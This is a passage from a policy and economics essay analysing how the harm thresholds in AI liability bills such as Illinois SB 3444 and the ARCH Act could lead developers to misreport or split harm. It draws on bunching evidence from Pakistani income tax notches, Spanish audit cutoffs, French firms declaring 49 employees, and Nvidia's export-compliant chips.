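SB 3444 would also reverse the incentive to reclassify harm. Under California's reporting rules, a developer benefits from showing that a criminal supervised the AI system, because the event may then fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. Under SB 3444, it would benefit from showing that the system acted alone, because a crime with meaningful human intervention is not critical harm unless it involves one of the listed weapons. If SB 3444 had passed alongside SB 315, the Illinois law with reporting rules like California's, a developer might have wanted to describe the same cyberattack as supervised when deciding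 whether to report it and as autonomous when sued. Because these accounts conflict, having to give both would probably have discouraged developers from the more brazen versions of either.

SB 3444 also lacks California's "single incident" wording and sets no time limit. A developer in California can use that wording to argue that related harms are separate events, whereas under SB 3444 it could argue that separate harms should be counted together. Suppose that over two years, agents running on one model commit 40 thefts of $30 million each without human involvement. The developer could add them up to $1.2 billion and claim immunity from all 40 victims' lawsuits. The victims would reply that each theft is its own harm. The bill's reference to the creation or use of "a" weapon slightly supports the victims, but the text does not settle the question for crimes. If courts accepted the developer's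 reading, companies that sued while the total was still $200 million might recover their losses, but those that sued after it passed $1 billion would get nothing.

The incentives also change during an incident. Below $1 billion in damage, each extra dollar of damage costs the developer 30 cents in expected payments. Above that, it costs a full dollar under the ARCH Act and nothing under SB 3444. A developer that deliberately let an attack continue would lose SB 3444's protection, but victims would struggle to prove that a slow response was reckless.

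### Adding up deaths over twelve months

Under the ARCH Act's aggregation rule, the 100 deaths or 500 injuries can all happen in one event, or they can add up over any twelve-month period across all the models that one company built or controls.

For example, a developer's medical chatbot might contribute to 40 deaths between January and June, its industrial control system might cause an explosion that kills 35 people in August, and an agent built on a third model might disrupt ambulance dispatch in November, killing 30. Each death toll is well below 100, but the total is 105. The developer cannot avoid the threshold by treating the deaths as three incidents or assigning them to three products. Reporting one incident for each software version, as the developer did in the earlier example of corrupted bank records, would not work for deaths under this clause.

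The bill refers to *any* twelve months, so 60 deaths from July to December and 55 from January to June count together as 115, even if neither calendar year reaches 100. A developer wouldn't gain much by moving a risky product into a subsidiary, because the definition of a frontier developer includes companies under common control, as long as the control extends to day-to-day decisions about developing, training, evaluating or releasing models. Deaths in other states also seem to count, since the bill applies whenever people in the state could buy or use the model.

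Aggregation gives the developer more opportunity to change its conduct. A company can't stop a sudden explosion at 99 deaths, but it can watch a count rise over several months. Suppose each death leads to $10 million in damages and victims again have a 30% chance of proving negligence. At 99 deaths, the developer expects to pay $297 million. The hundredth raises this to $1 billion, so avoiding it saves the developer an expected $703 million. A developer with 90 deaths counted by the ninth month would have a strong reason to withdraw the chatbot, which would be a good response, but an equally strong reason to argue that some of the 90 had died of something else.

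The rule leaves causation to the courts, and causation is hard to establish when harm is spread across many people. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. Suppose 130 patients died after following a chatbot's advice, and in each case there is a 75% chance that the advice caused the death. The best estimate is that the advice caused about 98 deaths, but a court that judged each case separately could count all 130. If the chance were 40%, the estimate would be 52, but the court could count none. The result may therefore depend heavily on whether the court judges each death separately or uses statistics for the whole group, and the bill does not specify which.

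It also doesn't require anyone to keep count. A victim's family would have no easy way to learn about the other 99. The developer receives complaints from everywhere and could best add them up, but it has the most to lose from doing so. Ramakrishnan argues that liability after the fact is "in certain respects perverse" as a way of governing frontier AI, and calls for government bodies or neutral experts to check how developers investigate risks before harm occurs. A count that depends on the developer's own files illustrates the problem. Class actions and court orders to produce documents would help, but only after enough families had sued.

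The bill also leaves a gap in how harm is attributed between developers. If two companies' chatbots each contribute to 60 deaths, neither company reaches 100. The answer is less clear if one company trained the underlying model and the other adapted it. The bill makes every frontier developer in the "chain of development" jointly and severally liable, which means that a victim can collect the full amount from any of them. If damage comes to $1.2 billion and the company that adapted the model was responsible for 30%, the original developer might pay everything and then seek $360 million from the other company. But this rule only divides liability after the threshold has been crossed. The bill doesn't specify whether the original developer also "developed" the adapted model for the purpose of counting deaths or damage toward the threshold.

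Timing is also a problem. A family that loses someone in January may not know until December whether strict liability applies. If it settles in March at a price that reflects a 30% chance of winning, it may have given up most of what its claim would be worth after the hundredth death. Developers would therefore have an incentive to settle early cases quickly. Deaths in settled cases should still count toward the total, because the definition refers to deaths, not lawsuits, but the families would probably have signed away any further payment. The bill gives people six years from discovering an injury to sue, so those who can afford to wait could see how the count develops. It is also unclear which event has to fall within the twelve months. If a patient takes a wrong dose in March and dies 13 months later, the developer and the family may disagree about which date matters.

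The property damage clause covers damage above $1 billion "in the aggregate" over twelve months, but it omits the words about several models from one developer. The definition opens by referring to harm caused by "an AI model", so a developer could argue that damage must be totaled separately for each model and that two versions causing $700 million each stay under the threshold. The institute's summary describes all the thresholds as applying per event or over twelve months, which suggests that the institute did not intend to treat property damage differently.

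### Unclear drafting

The example above assumed that the ARCH Act covers harm from the first dollar. That is the more natural reading, since a developer is strictly liable for "all catastrophic harm" and the definition treats the whole harm as catastrophic once it is large enough. But the bill doesn't address the point directly, though one more sentence could settle it either way. A developer could argue that strict liability covers only the part above $1 billion. On harm of $1,010 million, it would then expect to pay $300 million for the first billion and $10 million for the rest, or $310 million instead of $1,010 million. This would turn the notch into a kink and remove most of the reason to dispute a few million dollars of harm near the threshold.

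Another provision might remove the threshold altogether. Just before the clause that imposes strict liability for catastrophic harm, the bill declares frontier AI development abnormally dangerous "within the meaning of the common law" (the law judges make through their decisions). Common-law strict liability for such activities has no $1 billion minimum, and the bill preserves all existing common-law claims, so someone with a $40 million loss could argue that strict liability already applies. The summary, however, describes frontier development as ultra-hazardous "only when a frontier AI model causes catastrophic harm". A court would probably give weight to the bill's title and purpose, both of which concern catastrophes, but the operative sentence doesn't contain that limit.

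Any person "suffering catastrophic harm from a violation" of the liability section may sue. Read literally, no single victim suffers 100 deaths, and the section contains no prohibition that a developer could violate. Courts would presumably let each injured person sue for their own share. What counts as a violation matters more for the state attorney general, who could seek up to $5 million "per violation". The cap would be $500 million if 100 deaths counted as 100 violations, but only $5 million, a trivial amount next to the damages, if they counted as one.

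Several provisions also refer to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill does not define. One is the rule for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It makes a developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm during the five years after release. The general rule has neither a foreseeability test nor a five-year limit, so it is unclear whether the open-weight rule narrows a developer's liability or adds to it. If it narrows liability, the fifth anniversary of a release becomes another notch.

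The treatment of smaller models is similarly uncertain. The death count includes deaths caused by any of the developer's AI models, but strict liability applies to harm caused by a *frontier* model, which must be capable of causing a catastrophe. If the chatbot in the example with 105 deaths is too weak to qualify, the 40 deaths it caused might help bring the developer over the threshold without entitling those 40 families to claim under strict liability.

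Liability below the line also depends on other laws. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has published a companion bill that would apply ordinary product liability rules to AI, so that victims could recover by proving a defect. If that raised their chance of winning from 30% to 60%, the jump in expected liability at $1 billion would be $400 million in a state that adopted both bills, compared with $700 million in a state that adopted only the ARCH Act.

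SB 3444 is also loosely worded. A developer that accepts the European requirements or signs a federal agreement counts as having complied with "subsection (a)", which contains both the publication conditions and the recklessness condition. A lawyer could argue that signing the agreement satisfies both. The bill's synopsis makes this reading unlikely, because it lists the recklessness condition separately from the requirements that an agreement can satisfy.

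### The dispute over SB 3444

OpenAI supported SB 3444 at first. Cutinello (2026) describes the bill as an OpenAI initiative in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, a report on the April 9 hearing where Cunningham presented it. A company spokesperson said the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses, according to Munis (2026) in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*.

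Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told Munis that transparency legislation should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said the law typically does not consider the defendant's state of mind for highly dangerous activities, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness sets the bar "very low" for developers. Weil, who has written on strict liability for AI, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get nearly complete protection from liability for the most extreme events in return for meeting a weak requirement. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which campaigns for AI safety laws, cited a poll in which 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll question, as Wisor described it, mentioned neither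 the harm threshold nor the conditions, so it is limited evidence about this bill. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces the report with his comments.

In the bill's defense, its immunity is conditional, so Fernandez's "all liability" goes too far. A developer would still be liable if it was reckless or broke its own safety protocol before release. Victims would keep their ordinary claims for smaller disasters, and for large ones that did not involve a listed weapon or an autonomous crime. The shield would also have rewarded frontier developers for publishing safety plans, which no Illinois law required in February 2026.

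These points answer the charge of blanket immunity, but they don't explain why the protection should begin at $1 billion. If publishing a safety protocol is enough to excuse carelessness at $1 billion, it should be enough at $900 million. One could argue for shielding developers only from liability for the largest harms because damages on that scale could destroy a company. But Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported in May that Anthropic was about to raise $30 billion, so at least some developers could pay a $1 billion judgment and continue operating. A cap on damages would also protect a company from ruin while still giving victims some compensation.

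OpenAI changed its position in May, when its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote in testimony to the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She explained that the company had backed the bill as a step toward consistent national standards, and that some people had taken its silence on the safe harbor as an endorsement. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill, because very little of it would remain without the safe harbor. SB 3444 does not require developers to publish anything; they would have to publish only to qualify for the safe harbor. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had called it a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time", according to Transformer.

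By then, lawmakers had moved on to SB 315, which requires safety plans, incident reports and outside audits and contains no such shield. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it (Moore, *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). SB 3444 never left committee. The Senate extended its deadline four times and then, on May 22, sent it back to the Assignments Committee, where it had started (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). The text of the ARCH Act still has a blank for the state's name.

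## Pakistan's income tax notches

Neither SB 3444 nor the ARCH Act has ever applied to anyone, so evidence on how people respond to a large notch has to come from elsewhere. Some of the best comes from Pakistan's income tax. In the late 2000s, crossing an income cutoff there raised the tax rate on a person's whole income, which made the cutoff a notch. In most countries, the higher rate applies only to income above the cutoff, which makes it a kink. *Essays on Taxation in Limited Tax Capacity Environment* (Waseem, 2013) describes how Pakistani taxpayers responded to the notches, in a study Waseem carried out with Henrik Kleven. They published the study the same year as *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*.

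Self-employed people faced thirteen notches, which raised the average tax rate from 0 to 25%. Wage earners faced twenty smaller ones, which raised it to 20%. A self-employed person with an income of exactly 500,000 rupees (roughly $6,000 to $8,000 at the time) owed 50,000 rupees, or 10%. One more rupee of income raised the rate to 12.5% and the tax by about 12,500 rupees. For a wage earner with the same income, an extra rupee raised the tax by about 5,000 rupees.

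### The dominated range

Let z be the income at the cutoff, t the average tax rate there, and d the increase in the rate just past it. A person at the cutoff keeps (1 − t)z. A person who earns w more than that keeps (1 − t − d)(z + w). The dominated range ends where the two amounts are equal:

(1 − t − d)(z + w) = (1 − t)z

Subtracting (1 − t − d)z from both sides leaves (1 − t − d)w = dz, so the width of the range is

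w = dz ÷ (1 − t − d)

At 500,000 rupees, this is 12,500 ÷ 0.875, or about 14,286 rupees.

| Income | Tax | Income after tax |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 50,000 | 450,000 |
| 500,001 | 62,500 | 437,501 |
| 507,000 | 63,375 | 443,625 |
| 514,286 | 64,286 | 450,000 |
| 520,000 | 65,000 | 455,000 |

Someone who earned 507,000 rupees could have earned 7,000 less and taken home 6,375 more. Ordinary preferences for money and leisure can't explain that choice. Either the person hadn't noticed the notch, or changing their income was too much trouble, or they couldn't control it precisely enough. Economists call these obstacles frictions.

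Career prospects are a possible exception, since earning more this year might lead to a better wage later. That would matter most near the top of the range, where the immediate loss is small, so the two economists looked at the lower half of each range separately. They found almost the same share of people staying there.

The formula doesn't contain an elasticity. Even people who would never change how much they work in response to a tax rate should leave the dominated range, because leaving makes them richer without any extra work. At a kink, the same people would stay where they were. A notch can therefore produce a lot of bunching among people who barely respond to ordinary taxes.

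### Who moved and who stayed

The data covered every personal income tax return filed in Pakistan for 2006 to 2009, about 4 million. Fewer than 2% of working-age people had registered for income tax, the tax began above the 80th percentile of income, and more than 99% of filers were men. The data leave out people who illegally stayed out of the system, so the filers were probably more honest than average.

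The notches were all at round numbers, and about 60% of self-employed filers reported their income in whole thousands, so clustering at a notch could partly reflect rounding. Kleven and Waseem analyzed the other 40% separately. For the full group, they compared the clustering at each notch with the clustering at similar round numbers that had no notch. The results were broadly the same. A researcher could apply the second method to a register of AI incidents by checking whether losses cluster more at $1 billion than at $2 billion.

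Incomes bunched below every notch the study examined, and fewer people than expected reported incomes just above. Among self-employed people who did not report round numbers, the excess at the four notches from 300,000 to 600,000 rupees was 1.7 to 5.5 times the number of people a smooth curve predicted for a 500-rupee band. Among wage earners, whose notches were smaller, the excess was 0.3 to 0.8 times the predicted number.

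Many people stayed in the dominated range anyway. The table uses Waseem's estimates to compare the number of people there with the number the curve predicted.

| Cutoff in rupees | Self-employed people who stayed | Wage earners who stayed |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 68% | not estimated |
| 400,000 | 71% | 91% |
| 500,000 | 51% | 89% |
| 600,000 | 86% | 91% |
| 700,000 | not estimated | 87% |

These estimates imply that without frictions, bunching would have been about ten times larger for wage earners and two to seven times larger for the self-employed. The elasticities were still small, mostly between 0.05 and 0.25 for the self-employed and around 0.05 or lower for wage earners. At the 500,000-rupee notch, people unconstrained by frictions reduced their reported income by 30,500 to 40,000 rupees, even with an elasticity of only 0.06 to 0.08.

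Some of those who stayed seem to have misunderstood the tax. Around 15% to 30% of returns in the dominated ranges showed a tax bill that didn't match the declared income, compared with 5% to 10% in the bunching ranges. Few stayed for long. Among self-employed people who filed every year and did not use round numbers, 4.3% were in a dominated range in 2006, but only 0.11% were in one in all four years.

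Pakistan also had a notch that rewarded reclassification. A person who earned at least half of their income from self-employment paid the higher self-employed rates on all of it, including wages. These rates averaged 6 percentage points higher for people with both kinds of income. Many reported a self-employment share just under 50%, and the most responsive appear to have cut theirs by as much as 37 percentage points. Tax returns can't show whether they relabeled income or earned less from their businesses. A small cluster of people reported exactly 50%, which triggered the higher rates. At every other cutoff in the system, the lower rate still applied at the exact cutoff, so some of these people may have aimed for the 50% line and misread the rule.

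### Kinks and self-employment

Kinks give people less reason than notches to adjust their income, and the evidence from them is less consistent. In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, Saez (2010) examined American tax returns and found clear bunching at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low earners, but only among the self-employed. He also found bunching at the threshold where income tax begins, but at no other kink.

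Saez says a simple model of tax evasion can explain the result for self-employed people, and the Pakistani results also fit that explanation. Employers in Pakistan reported most wages to the tax authority, while self-employed people reported their own income and faced few audits. But self-employed people can also change their hours more easily than employees on fixed contracts, so their bunching does not by itself prove misreporting.

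### Spanish firms just under €6 million

Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, studied a notch that resembles a reporting duty more closely than a tax does. Since 1995, a special unit of the Spanish tax authority has monitored firms with annual revenue above about €6 million. Firms on both sides of the line face the same main tax rates and the same paperwork, but the special unit has more auditors per firm, and they are better qualified.

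The 2015 working-paper version uses 285,570 sets of annual accounts from 1995 to 2007, with revenues between €3 million and €9 million. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found substantial bunching just below the line. On average, firms that would otherwise have been somewhat above it reported about €94,000 less revenue. Those that moved below it reported between €276,000 and €520,000 less, or 4.6% to 8.7% of their revenue.

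To find out whether these firms had sold less or hidden sales, the two economists compared spending on materials and wages with reported revenue. A firm that hides sales still has to pay for the materials and labor behind them, so both kinds of spending look large relative to its reported revenue. If firms had cut production, their model predicts that both would look small, because firms that shrink to get under the line are more productive than those already there and need less of everything for each euro of sales. Cheating firms may also overstate their materials to reduce their profit and value-added taxes, and pay some wages in cash to avoid payroll tax.

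| What firms below the line are doing | Materials as a share of revenue, just above the line | Wages as a share of revenue, just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Producing less | Higher | Higher |
| Hiding sales | Lower | Lower |
| Hiding sales and wages, overstating materials | Lower | Higher |
| Actual accounts | Fell from almost 80% to 78% | Rose from 10% to 11% |

The accounts are consistent with widespread misreporting and rule out lower production as the only explanation, but they don't show how much of the bunching came from each. The same pattern could appear if firms with many workers found it harder to cheat, since any employee might reveal it. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez reject this explanation because sectors with larger workforces did not bunch noticeably less, but that comparison covers only 16 sectors and can't rule out differences between firms within a sector.

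Firms that sold mainly to other businesses bunched more. The average reduction was between €110,000 and €150,000 in metal and equipment manufacturing, compared with €60,000 to €70,000 in retail, restaurants and hotels. Business customers record their purchases to claim tax credits, so an auditor can compare their books with the seller's, whereas diners rarely keep receipts. The firms most worried about extra auditors were therefore those with the most evidence for an auditor to find. Something similar may apply to AI developers whose internal logs would give an investigator a lot of evidence.

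The working paper also reports that firms did not bunch at a separate revenue cutoff for a lower corporate tax rate, and treats this as a sign of how much they feared closer monitoring. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the lower rate saved firms little. According to the 2017 online appendix by Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, the 5-percentage-point reduction applied only to the first €90,121 of profit, and later to the first €120,202. A firm could save at most about €4,500 a year, or €6,000 under the later limit, which is hardly enough to justify keeping a second set of books.

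The working paper mentions anecdotal evidence that some Spanish firms divided themselves into several legal entities to stay under the revenue line, the corporate equivalent of harm-splitting. Spain's aggregation rule left room for this because it adds together the revenue of companies that file taxes as one consolidated group, which requires the parent to own at least 75% of each subsidiary, but not the revenue of other companies in the same wider corporate group. The ARCH Act's test of common control would be harder to avoid by setting up subsidiaries.

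### How much bunching can measure

Blomquist, Newey and colleagues, in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, object to inferring an elasticity from bunching. Suppose 500 people bunch at a kink. If there would have been 100 people per $1,000 of income above that point without the kink, the bunchers came from up to $5,000 away, but if there would have been 250, they came from up to $2,000 away. Bunching shows that people responded, but the estimated size of the response depends on the income distribution a researcher assumes.

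Researchers often answer that the affected stretch is narrow, so the number of people per dollar can't change much within it. Bertanha and colleagues point out that this is circular because the width of the stretch depends on the elasticity being estimated. Blomquist and colleagues also show that even the full distribution of taxable income would not identify the elasticity if preferences could vary without restriction.

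Their result covers notches as well as kinks. To estimate elasticities for Pakistani taxpayers, who differed from one another and could not all adjust their incomes freely, Kleven and Waseem assumed that incomes would have been smoothly distributed without the notch and that the share of people unable to adjust was the same throughout the affected income range. Waseem acknowledges that the second assumption is much stronger. The elasticities of 0.05 to 0.25 are therefore less certain than the finding that people moved below the notches while many others stayed in ranges where they were losing money.

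Most replies to the objection accept a range instead of a single number. Blomquist and Newey calculated bounds for Saez's data by assuming that the underlying distribution only rises or only falls near the kink. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) also derives bounds, without assuming a particular mathematical form for people's preferences. It suggests comparing the data with a place or period without the cutoff. For AI incidents, that might mean comparing reported losses in states with and without a $1 billion threshold, if enough losses were ever reported.

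*Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* models the obstacles directly, using the spread of people around a cutoff. Its simulations suggest that standard methods can underestimate elasticities and overstate the precision of those estimates. In South African tax records, it finds that people and firms appear to treat the point where tax begins as a notch, although it is only a kink. If developers made the same mistake, rewriting the ARCH Act so that strict liability covered only harm above $1 billion might not remove all the bunching at that threshold. But a company with expert lawyers seems less likely to make that mistake than an ordinary taxpayer.

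The most recent theory, including Huang's work on rare events, focuses on kinks. *Identification of Causal Effects with a Bunching Design* (2025) describes each person by two choices, the one they would make if the rule below the kink applied everywhere and the one they would make if the rule above it did. People bunch at the kink when the first choice is above it and the second is below it.

### From income to harm

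The jump in liability at a harm threshold could be far larger than the jump in tax at any of Pakistan's notches. A self-employed person who ignored the 500,000-rupee notch lost at most about $200. In the earlier example of a developer facing a 30% chance of losing a negligence case, the ARCH Act would add $700 million in expected liability at the threshold. Ordinary people often overlook a $200 loss, but a frontier developer would be very unlikely to overlook a $700 million one, so the high shares of Pakistanis who did not move below a notch are probably a poor guide to how many companies would ignore a harm threshold.

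The dominated range would also be much wider. In Pakistan it ended after 14,286 rupees because the extra income eventually made up for the extra tax. A developer gains nothing from causing more harm, so under the ARCH Act every figure above $1 billion is worse for it than exactly $1 billion, and the range has no upper end. If recorded damage were $1.2 billion, getting the figure down to $990 million would reduce the developer's expected payment from $1.2 billion to $297 million. The limit on the response is how far anyone can plausibly move the figure.

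How easily a developer can adjust a harm figure depends on who reports it. Hospitals and coroners record deaths separately from the developer, just as Pakistani employers report wages separately from the employee. A developer's own estimate of lost data or business is more like self-employment income, and seems much easier to adjust. The Spanish method suggests a way to check for this. If developers reported damage just below $1 billion and insurers' payments were unusually high relative to that figure, the developers were probably understating the damage.

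Unlike a taxpayer choosing how much to earn, a developer mostly can't choose in advance how much harm an incident will cause. Bunching in harm figures would therefore suggest more strongly than bunching in incomes that people were changing what they report. For the same reason, incidents just above a threshold aren't evidence of frictions in the way that taxpayers just above a notch were in Pakistan. Those taxpayers had made a mistake or been unable to adjust, but an incident recorded at $1.02 billion may have caused exactly that much damage.

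## French firms at 49 employees and chips under export limits

Economists had to infer hidden sales in Spain from what firms spent on materials and wages, but French data allow a more direct check because employers report their workforce to two different authorities. Many duties in French employment law begin at 50 employees, and a large number of firms declared 49. Payroll records suggest that many of those firms had more than 49 employees, although economists had taken their number as evidence that the duties kept companies small.

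### Duties that begin at 50 employees

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) lists the obligations a French firm took on when it reached 50 employees. The firm had to set up and fund a works council, which represents employees in dealings with management. It also had to form a health and safety committee, share profits with its employees, accept a union representative if workers wanted one, and send the labor ministry monthly details of its employment contracts. Dismissing ten or more people at once also became much more expensive.

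French firms bunched just below the 50-employee threshold on their tax returns. In 2018, 1,213 firms declared 49 employees and only 537 declared 50, according to *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l’approche des seuils d’effectif ?* (Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah, 2025), an evaluation by the government's strategy agency.

### An estimated loss of 3.4% of GDP

Garicano and colleagues used this pattern to estimate what the duties cost the economy. In their model, which comes from the economist Robert Lucas, people differ in managerial ability and better managers run larger firms. Without the regulation, the number of firms would fall with size along a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The duties act like a tax on labor that a firm pays only above 49 employees. There should therefore be a bulge at 49, a gap just above it, and then a lower line, since firms that pay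 the tax hire fewer people.

The three economists had tax records for all French firms from 1995 to 2007 and fitted the model to manufacturers in 2000. They found that the duties cost as much as a 2.3% tax on wages, and that the gap ended at about 59 employees. The 2.3% figure depends on an assumption about how much less each extra worker adds under the same manager. Other assumptions they tried gave figures between 0.7% and 5.9%.

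The cost to the whole economy depends on how far wages can fall. If large firms hire fewer people, wages should drop, which makes it cheaper for small firms to expand. In France, the minimum wage and strong unions limit that drop. The main estimate therefore assumes that wages fall only 70% as far as they would in a fully flexible market.

| | Fully flexible wages | Wages fall 70% as far |
|---|---|---|
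| Total loss | 1.3% of GDP | 3.4% of GDP |
| Jobs lost | Almost none | About 140,000 |
| Size of small firms | Up 9% | Up about 6% |
| Size of large firms | Down 2.5% | Down about 5% |

With flexible wages, lost output is only 0.02% of GDP. Nearly all of the 1.3% loss is money and time firms spend on compliance, which the paper treats as waste. Most of the additional loss in the second column comes from unemployment.

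### Payroll records without a spike

Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, looked at how the authorities collected these headcounts. On the tax return, the employer reports only the average of its headcounts at the end of each quarter. For social security, the employer must declare every employee separately, with dates and hours, and faces heavy fines for errors. When the researchers recalculated the tax return number from the social security records, using the same definition, the spike at 49 disappeared.

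Random mistakes can't explain the difference. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022), the longer working paper behind the brief, compares each firm's declared size with its recalculated size for 2002 to 2015. Only 10% to 20% of firms declared exactly the recalculated figure, so errors were common at every size. But the share of firms declaring too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% around the threshold. Under-reporting by exactly one employee jumped among firms with 50 employees, under-reporting by exactly two jumped among firms with 51, and similar jumps continued past 70. Over-reporting showed no such pattern.

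Firms risked very little by reporting a false number on this line of the return. The number generally did not affect their tax, so the tax authority did not check it, and labor inspectors concentrated on workers whom firms had not declared at all. Yet it was often the only figure unions and employees could see. The main duties legally depended on a different number, the full-time equivalent workforce, which counts two half-time workers as one, but outsiders couldn't calculate it.

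In practice, works councils followed the declared figure. The share of firms that had a council, or had at least tried to elect one, jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared workforce reached 50, but hardly changed when the full-time equivalent workforce reached 50. Profit-sharing payments followed the same pattern.

Even auditors with access to a firm's records can disagree about whether it has legally reached 50 employees. Askenazy and colleagues describe a firm that paid no profit share for 2005 because it claimed to have fewer than 50. An auditor for the works council later calculated 50.31 workers for November 2004 and 50.14 for March 2005, while the employer's auditor calculated 49.98 and 49.33. Employees sued in 2009, and France's highest civil court accepted the higher figures in 2017. A count of serious injuries under SB 53 would be at least as open to dispute.

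These firms had declared their workers to social security and then written a smaller total on a form that nobody checked. Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting but doubted that it mattered much, pointing to fines, prison sentences and 2,190 state inspectors. They also argued that workers are much harder to hide than sales, but these firms misreported their totals without hiding workers.

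Garicano and colleagues also found that investment per worker and hours per worker rose near the threshold, as if firms were avoiding new hires. This looks more like a real change in behavior than the spike does, but underreported headcounts could produce some of it. Where these ratios use the declared workforce, a firm with 53 employees that declares 49 will appear to invest 8% more per worker than it does.

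### Lost output and lost enforcement

The estimate of 3.4% of GDP depends heavily on whether firms actually stay below 50 employees or only report that they do. Suppose a firm with 53 employees declares 49. It produces as much as before, but its employees may go without a works council or a share of the profits. If another firm wants 53 employees but stops hiring at 49, the economy loses whatever those four people would have produced there beyond what they produce elsewhere. Both firms report 49 employees on their tax returns, and a model that treats both as having stopped hiring will overstate the lost output.

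The model also assumes that firms above the line bear the full cost of the duties. More than half of single-site firms with about 70 full-time equivalent employees had not reported a works council election to the government. Some may have held elections without reporting them, but many were probably not complying, so the duties can't have cost them as much as the model assumes.

Firms that declared 50 employees earned a profit of about €5,300 per employee a year, compared with about €6,400 for firms just below the line. For a firm of 50, the difference is about €55,000 a year. Askenazy and colleagues estimate that works councils and profit-sharing account for about €40,000 of this. Much of that money went from owners to workers, so it was not lost to the economy. Firms that declared 49 employees added about as many actual employees over the next year as firms that declared more than 50.

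Askenazy and colleagues do not claim that the duties have no economic cost. Garicano and colleagues can reply that their 2.3% comes mainly from the lower line beyond the gap, and that payroll data gave similar estimates. Later work by Mikayelyan and colleagues gives them some support. In payroll-based data, firms do not pile up at 49 employees, but from 2015 to 2022 there were on average about 4,400 more firms with 30 to 49 employees than a power law predicts. If all of these extra firms had grown past the threshold, France would have had 15% more firms with at least 50 employees in 2018. Mikayelyan and colleagues call the effect modest and note that something other than the threshold could have caused it.

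So the threshold probably had a small effect on how many people firms employed and a much larger effect on how many they reported. The government can soften the threshold if firms are holding back on hiring, but if they are misreporting their headcount, it can check their figures against the payroll records it already has, as Askenazy and colleagues recommend.

### The PACTE law

France softened the threshold in the PACTE law of May 2019. Since January 2020, many duties have applied only after a firm has had at least 50 employees for five consecutive calendar years. Previously, the main duties applied once a firm had spent 12 months at or above 50 employees within three years. The change covers profit-sharing, but works councils are still subject to a separate counting method.

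Option Finance's *Décryptage des mesures sociales de la loi Pacte* (2019) explains that a single calendar year below the threshold ends the duties and restarts the five-year count. A firm could therefore employ 60 people for four years, drop to 49 for one year and begin again. In *Amendement No 520*, National Assembly members El Guerrab, Brial and Pancher warned that the rule would encourage this kind of avoidance and proposed three years instead, but they did not pursue the amendment.

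Mikayelyan and colleagues evaluated the change for the committee that monitors the law. Bunching on tax returns has declined. In 2017, 38 firms declared 50 or 51 employees for every 100 that declared 48 or 49. By 2022, the figure had risen to 52. But half of the increase had occurred by 2019, before the five-year rule took effect. Another possible cause is the official headcount that the agency collecting social security contributions has sent firms every year since 2018. Employers may be less willing to declare 49 employees just after receiving an official count of 53.

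The payroll data show no effect of the law so far. The estimated excess of firms with 30 to 49 employees was 4,137 in 2018 and 4,792 in 2022. A firm that first reached 50 employees in 2020 would not owe the affected duties until 2025. This delay greatly reduced the immediate burden of crossing the threshold, so one might have expected more firms to cross it. Either those duties had not been keeping many firms below 50, or managers were planning more than five years ahead. The data end too early to show whether firms drop to 49 in the fifth year.

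The evaluation also tested for workforce equivalents of harm-splitting and reclassification. Independent firms approaching 50 employees were not unusually likely to become part of a corporate group within three years, as they might if they were dividing their staff among subsidiaries. French law makes such splitting less useful because a court or an agreement can treat related companies as one "economic and social unit" and count their employees together. Firms near the threshold didn't use more interns or apprentices either, even though these workers do not count toward the 50. The evaluation could not test for outsourcing, which Perraudin, Thévenot and Valentin (2013) found French industrial firms had used to avoid thresholds between 1984 and 2003.

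A bill in the French Senate would raise the threshold from 50 employees to 100. If employers still control the public headcount figure, some of the bunching at 49 would presumably move to 99.

### Nvidia's A800 and H800

An employer can't always keep its workforce at exactly 49, because people resign and orders arrive unexpectedly. A chip designer has much finer control over a product. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export advanced AI chips to China, with a presumption that it would refuse them. A chip needed a license only if it reached two limits at once:

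- a total rate of data transfer to and from other chips of 600 gigabytes per second, according to ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022);
- a processing performance of 4,800, which SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* describes as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation.

Nvidia's A100 had a transfer rate of exactly 600 and a processing performance of 4,992, so the government may well have set both limits with that chip in mind. Nvidia replaced it for Chinese customers with the A800, which had the same processing performance but a transfer rate of 400. The H800 was a similar replacement for the newer, faster H100.

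CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that these chips were legal. The A800 really did exchange data more slowly, so the change was real and nobody had to misreport anything. But it did little to achieve the government's goal of holding back Chinese AI. SemiAnalysis reported that the two chips performed almost as well as the originals in real AI applications, and that hundreds of thousands had gone to China.

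### Performance density and the H20

In October 2023, the department dropped the limit on transfer rates. Under the new test, as described in Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023), a chip is restricted if its processing performance is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimeters.

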